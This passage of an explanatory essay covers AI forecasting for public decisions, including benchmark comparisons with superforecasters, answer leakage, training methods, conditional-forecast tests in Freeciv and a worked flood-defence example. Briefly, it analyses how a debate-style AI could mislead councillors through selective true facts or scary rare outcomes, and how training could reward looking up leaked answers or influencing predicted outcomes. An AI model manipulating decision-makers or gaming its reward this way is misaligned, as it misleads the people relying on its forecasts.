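| – cellars only | 8% | 15% |
| – the hospital as well | 2% | 0% |

The council would choose plan A based on the first two rows. The second system then splits "some flooding", which shows the danger to the hospital, and the council changes to plan B. If the first system loses whenever a split changes the council's choice, it should mention the hospital from the start. Ideally, it would use the fewest groups for which no further split could change that choice.

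This should be easier than an open debate, because claims can be checked against the full forecast. A simple program can add up the probabilities, so neither system can invent a number. Each can mislead only by choosing which true facts to show. Hudson would keep these systems separate from the predictors, so that a reward for persuading people doesn't affect the forecasts.

The proposal is still a sketch, and its obvious weak point is that the second system wins by changing the council's mind, whether or not the decision improves. It might split off a gruesome accident with a one-in-a-million chance and frighten the councillors away from the better plan. The first system could respond by pointing to equally gruesome accidents under the other plan, but no scoring rule for predictors affects whether the councillors would then weigh them sensibly.

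## How good are AI forecasts for real decisions today?

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones on ordinary questions about the next few months. But most of the evidence comes from unconditional questions, and a council choosing a flood defence needs conditional forecasts of what would happen under each option. AI systems seem to be worse at conditional forecasts, which are also hard to grade.

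### AI against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records, on questions about events that haven't happened yet. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from data series such as share prices. Earlier in 2026, the superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. By July, several systems were statistically level with them, as the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported. The difference between the superforecasters and the leading system, from Cassi AI, was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

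The human sample in this comparison is old and small. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but the institute itself warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

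The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct test. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and the ten best AI programs ("bots") answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers. The Pros can discuss their forecasts, which the bots can't see. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions, 99 of which the Pros also answered. Metaculus picks the ten bots by their results on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't affect the selection.

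For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability).

This is 100 times the difference between two log scores, so it has the same form as Hudson's zero-sum joint score. The table combines the spring report with *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Tournament | Bots' average score against the Pros | Pros significantly ahead? |
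|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave 70% to what actually happened, the bots typically gave about 57%. At −1.25, the bots would have given about 69%. The 95% confidence interval for spring runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been anywhere from about three percentage points behind to slightly ahead on such a question.

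These results are for a team of the best bots. In summer, all 274 bots combined scored −12.08, and four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. A council that bought an arbitrary AI forecaster might therefore get much worse forecasts than it would expect from the headlines.

On 5 September 2026, AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open competition, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A month earlier, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compared such tournaments to exhibition matches. Metaculus's comparison of AI systems with the Pros is better evidence because it was designed to measure the difference between them.

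### What happens without a market price?

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see a recent market price for each event. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than that price. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found none that were demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

The institute also ran its own basic models on the same questions, with and without the price. Dominus reports the results on an index where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while using the price itself as the forecast would have scored 70.9.

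The *Financial Times* found something similar when it tested an AI system on past US Federal Reserve decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system matched the market but, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers.

The basic models did poorly without a market price, which shows that a good score on market questions can come mostly from the market. This matters to a council because there is unlikely to be a market on whether its embankment will hold. The basic models' results don't show how Cassi's system, which does its own research, would perform on such a question.

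### When the answers leak

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often test their systems on past events. This test is fair only if the system has no information from after the forecast date. A language model's training data may include the result, and a search tool may find a later article or an old page that someone has since updated.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, discusses AIA Forecaster, which had an average Brier loss of 0.108 on two ForecastBench rounds, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better). The answers were already known when the system was tested, so its searches could have turned them up. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results.

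That could still matter because the lead is also small. A system with a true loss of 0.111 would score 0.108 if it found the answers to 2.7% of the questions. A small share of leaky search results can also affect many questions. If each forecast used 20 results and leaks were independent, 28% of forecasts would involve at least one leak, although many leaks might not give away the answer.

The developers also compared the system with market prices on 64 questions that were still open in August 2025, so the answers could not have leaked. They said that 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

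### How developers train AI forecasters

Developers build most AI forecasters by adding software around a general language model. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and gets forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

Developers can improve AI forecasting software by testing it on past questions. They give the system only the information available at the time, change its instructions or sources, and check whether its forecasts improve. People can't retry old questions this way because they can't forget the outcomes.

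Some companies also train the model itself to forecast. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) describes a small model that runs on a single graphics processor and can be trained for a customer's own field. One method, which Turtel and colleagues used, is reinforcement learning on resolved questions. In a simple version, the model answers the same question several times, and training strengthens the reasoning behind answers that score above average.

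Suppose a model made three forecasts for an event, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happened. Their Brier scores are −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, for an average of −0.19. Training would make the reasoning behind the 60% and 80% forecasts more likely, because they scored above average, and the reasoning behind the 40% forecast less likely. On one question this may just reward overconfidence, but over thousands of questions a strictly proper score favours honest probabilities.

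Training a model on outcomes that are already fixed can't reward it for influencing them. But leaked answers are a problem here too. If the model can find the answer, training rewards it for looking it up instead of learning to forecast.

Live results can also influence development, since companies may keep whichever version performs best in tournaments or trading. A bot has little influence over the outcome of a typical tournament question, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver, but forecasts that people trade on have more. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, told The Straits Times (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that AI forecasts were probably already having a small effect on markets, because some customers trade on them. Mantic has also worked for the British government. Choosing versions by their live record could therefore reward forecasts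 that influence the outcomes they predict, though there are apparently no documented cases.

### Why conditional forecasts are hard to grade

A city deciding whether to build a flood wall can score only the forecast for the option it chooses, so a large error about the other option can go unnoticed. Suppose the true flood risk is 10% with the wall and 18% without it. One forecaster says 10% and 18%, and another says 10% and 60%. If the city builds the wall, both get the same score, even though the second greatly exaggerates how much the wall reduces the risk. Scoring forecasts for hundreds of cities would test whether those for the chosen options were accurate, but it wouldn't reveal what would have happened in each city under the other option.

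AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. Experts at the institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, but expected it to improve gradually. They are working on a better test.

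Companies already sell AI forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a tool that forecasts an outcome both with and without a condition. The documentation directs users to a separate function for causal questions about their own choices, and it gives no accuracy figures for either.

Another option is to ask for a separate forecast for each combination of relevant circumstances, such as deep or light snow. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for an AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company is trying something like this, but there are no known studies of how well it works.

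### Testing both branches in a game

In a computer game, researchers can see what would have happened if one thing had been different. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations grow, trade and fight. The researchers copied a saved game, changed one thing and let the new version run. In small trials, they gave a civilization 500 extra gold or changed its government to a republic. Each of the nine models made better forecasts for the altered game, on average, when told about the change.

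Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger test with 1,900 decision points from 475 games. They compared the change that each model predicted with the real difference between the altered and unaltered games. Their measure of accuracy is

1 − (total error in the predicted effects / total size of the real effects).

In the main setting, ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but all eleven predicted the size of effects worse than a forecaster who always predicts no effect. On a scale where that forecaster scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine scored below −0.3. The models overreacted, often changing their forecasts as much for edits that did almost nothing as for edits that had real effects.

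An error like this could easily lead to a bad decision. Suppose a €1 million barrier would really reduce the risk of a €10 million flood by 8 percentage points. It would save €800,000 on average, so it isn't worth building. A forecaster who predicts a reduction of 20 points gets the direction right but scores −0.5 on this measure. Based on that forecast, the barrier would save €2 million on average and seem worth building.

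Better information helped a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from −0.60 to +0.13 when it had software tools and a manual containing the game's rules and patterns from other games. This suggests that a city should give its forecasters a good engineering model of the river rather than rely on their general knowledge. The size of the benefit may differ, though, because a river's behavior isn't known as exactly as a game's rules.

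The games also show that models forecast rare disasters poorly. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) argues that more capable models can make worse forecasts when it matters most. Lee and colleagues report one of its results, in which models forecast a civilization's treasury 180 to 210 turns ahead. The treasury fell below the models' 10th-percentile forecast about half the time, when it should have done so only 10% of the time. Wars and conquests in Freeciv can break a steady trend, much as an exceptional storm can.

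### Does better forecasting lead to better decisions?

Li and colleagues also tested whether forecasts and advice from one AI helped another AI play Freeciv. They ran 36 games in which the player either reviewed its own plan or got help from one of four models. Compared with reviewing its own plan, advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the player's score by an estimated 1.40 and 1.28 points. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by an estimated 0.66 points, even though Kimi made the best ordinary forecasts of the four.

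In one game, the player treated a forecast chance of losing a city as a certainty. Claude corrected this and told the player to spend its remaining gold on one well-defended position, which saved two cities. In another game, Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the player's research suffered.

The player was a language model, so the experiment can't show how often people would misread a forecast or rely on it too much. But human experts do use numbers they see. Dominus quotes a superforecaster who, when shown a market price of 36%, thought it was "about right". That may have been good judgement, but showing two advisers the same forecast can make their opinions less independent.

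### A hypothetical example: choosing between two flood defences

Suppose a city wants to protect itself from flooding for the next 20 years. It can build a wall for €20 million or an upstream floodwater basin for €24 million. A damaging flood would cost €100 million, and for simplicity we assume there will be at most one.

**Listing actions and outcomes.** The city describes each project in detail, including its location, size and opening date. It defines what counts as a damaging flood and adds outcomes it can check sooner, such as the final building cost and each year's highest water level. Current AI systems can draft these questions, and Shevlane says the most advanced systems already write their own. Officials must still decide what matters to the city, and engineers must supply the measurements and river model.

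**Getting two sets of forecasts.** The city gives the same information to two AI systems from different companies, and neither sees the other's answers. Current systems can do this easily, but each system's answers may vary by chance from run to run. In *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, researchers ran the same Claude Opus forecaster eight times on each of 200 questions. On 38% of the questions, some runs gave a probability above 50% and others gave one below. The city therefore runs each system several times and uses its median forecast.

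| | Wall | Basin |
|---|---|---|
| System A's flood risk | 10% | 5% |
| System B's flood risk | 12% | 14% |
| Expected total cost, using the average | €31 million | €33.5 million |
| Expected total cost, using the lower risk | €30 million | €29 million |

**Handling disagreement.** The wall comes out ahead if the city averages the forecasts, but the basin does under Hudson's optimistic rule. The city should have chosen its rule before seeing the numbers, because otherwise officials could pick whichever rule supports the project they already prefer. It should also find out why the systems disagree. Suppose B explains that gates on similar basins often jam because nobody maintains them. The city then adds a €500,000 maintenance contract, sends both systems the new description and asks for new forecasts without showing them the earlier ones.

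A still gives the basin a 5% risk, and B now gives it 6%. The basin's expected cost is €30 million using the average and €29.5 million using the lower risk, so it is cheaper than the wall under both rules. But if its true risk is above 6.5% and the forecasts for the wall are right, the wall is cheaper. Current systems can explain and revise their forecasts, but the results from Freeciv give little reason to trust those forecasts to within one percentage point. The city's engineers should check the estimate before anyone signs a contract.

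**Recording the choice.** The city stores the questions, the information it supplied, the version of each system, all the forecasts and the decision rule. Ordinary software can do this. The record has to include the forecasts for the wall, even though nobody will be able to score them, so that later officials can see why the city chose the basin.

Software can score the forecasts, but the city has to wait 20 years for the main result. If there is no flood, A's Brier score for the basin is −0.0025 and B's is −0.0036, so A scores 0.0011 higher. This is almost no evidence about which system was better, because both forecast that a flood was unlikely. If the true risk is 5%, A's average lead would need about 7,600 independent decisions like this one to reach twice its standard error.

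Both systems will also be obsolete long before the result arrives, so the score can't improve them or give their developers much reason to care. The building cost and yearly water levels would provide earlier feedback, especially if many cities pooled their records. But a system could predict ordinary water levels very well and still be badly wrong about the storm that overwhelms the basin.
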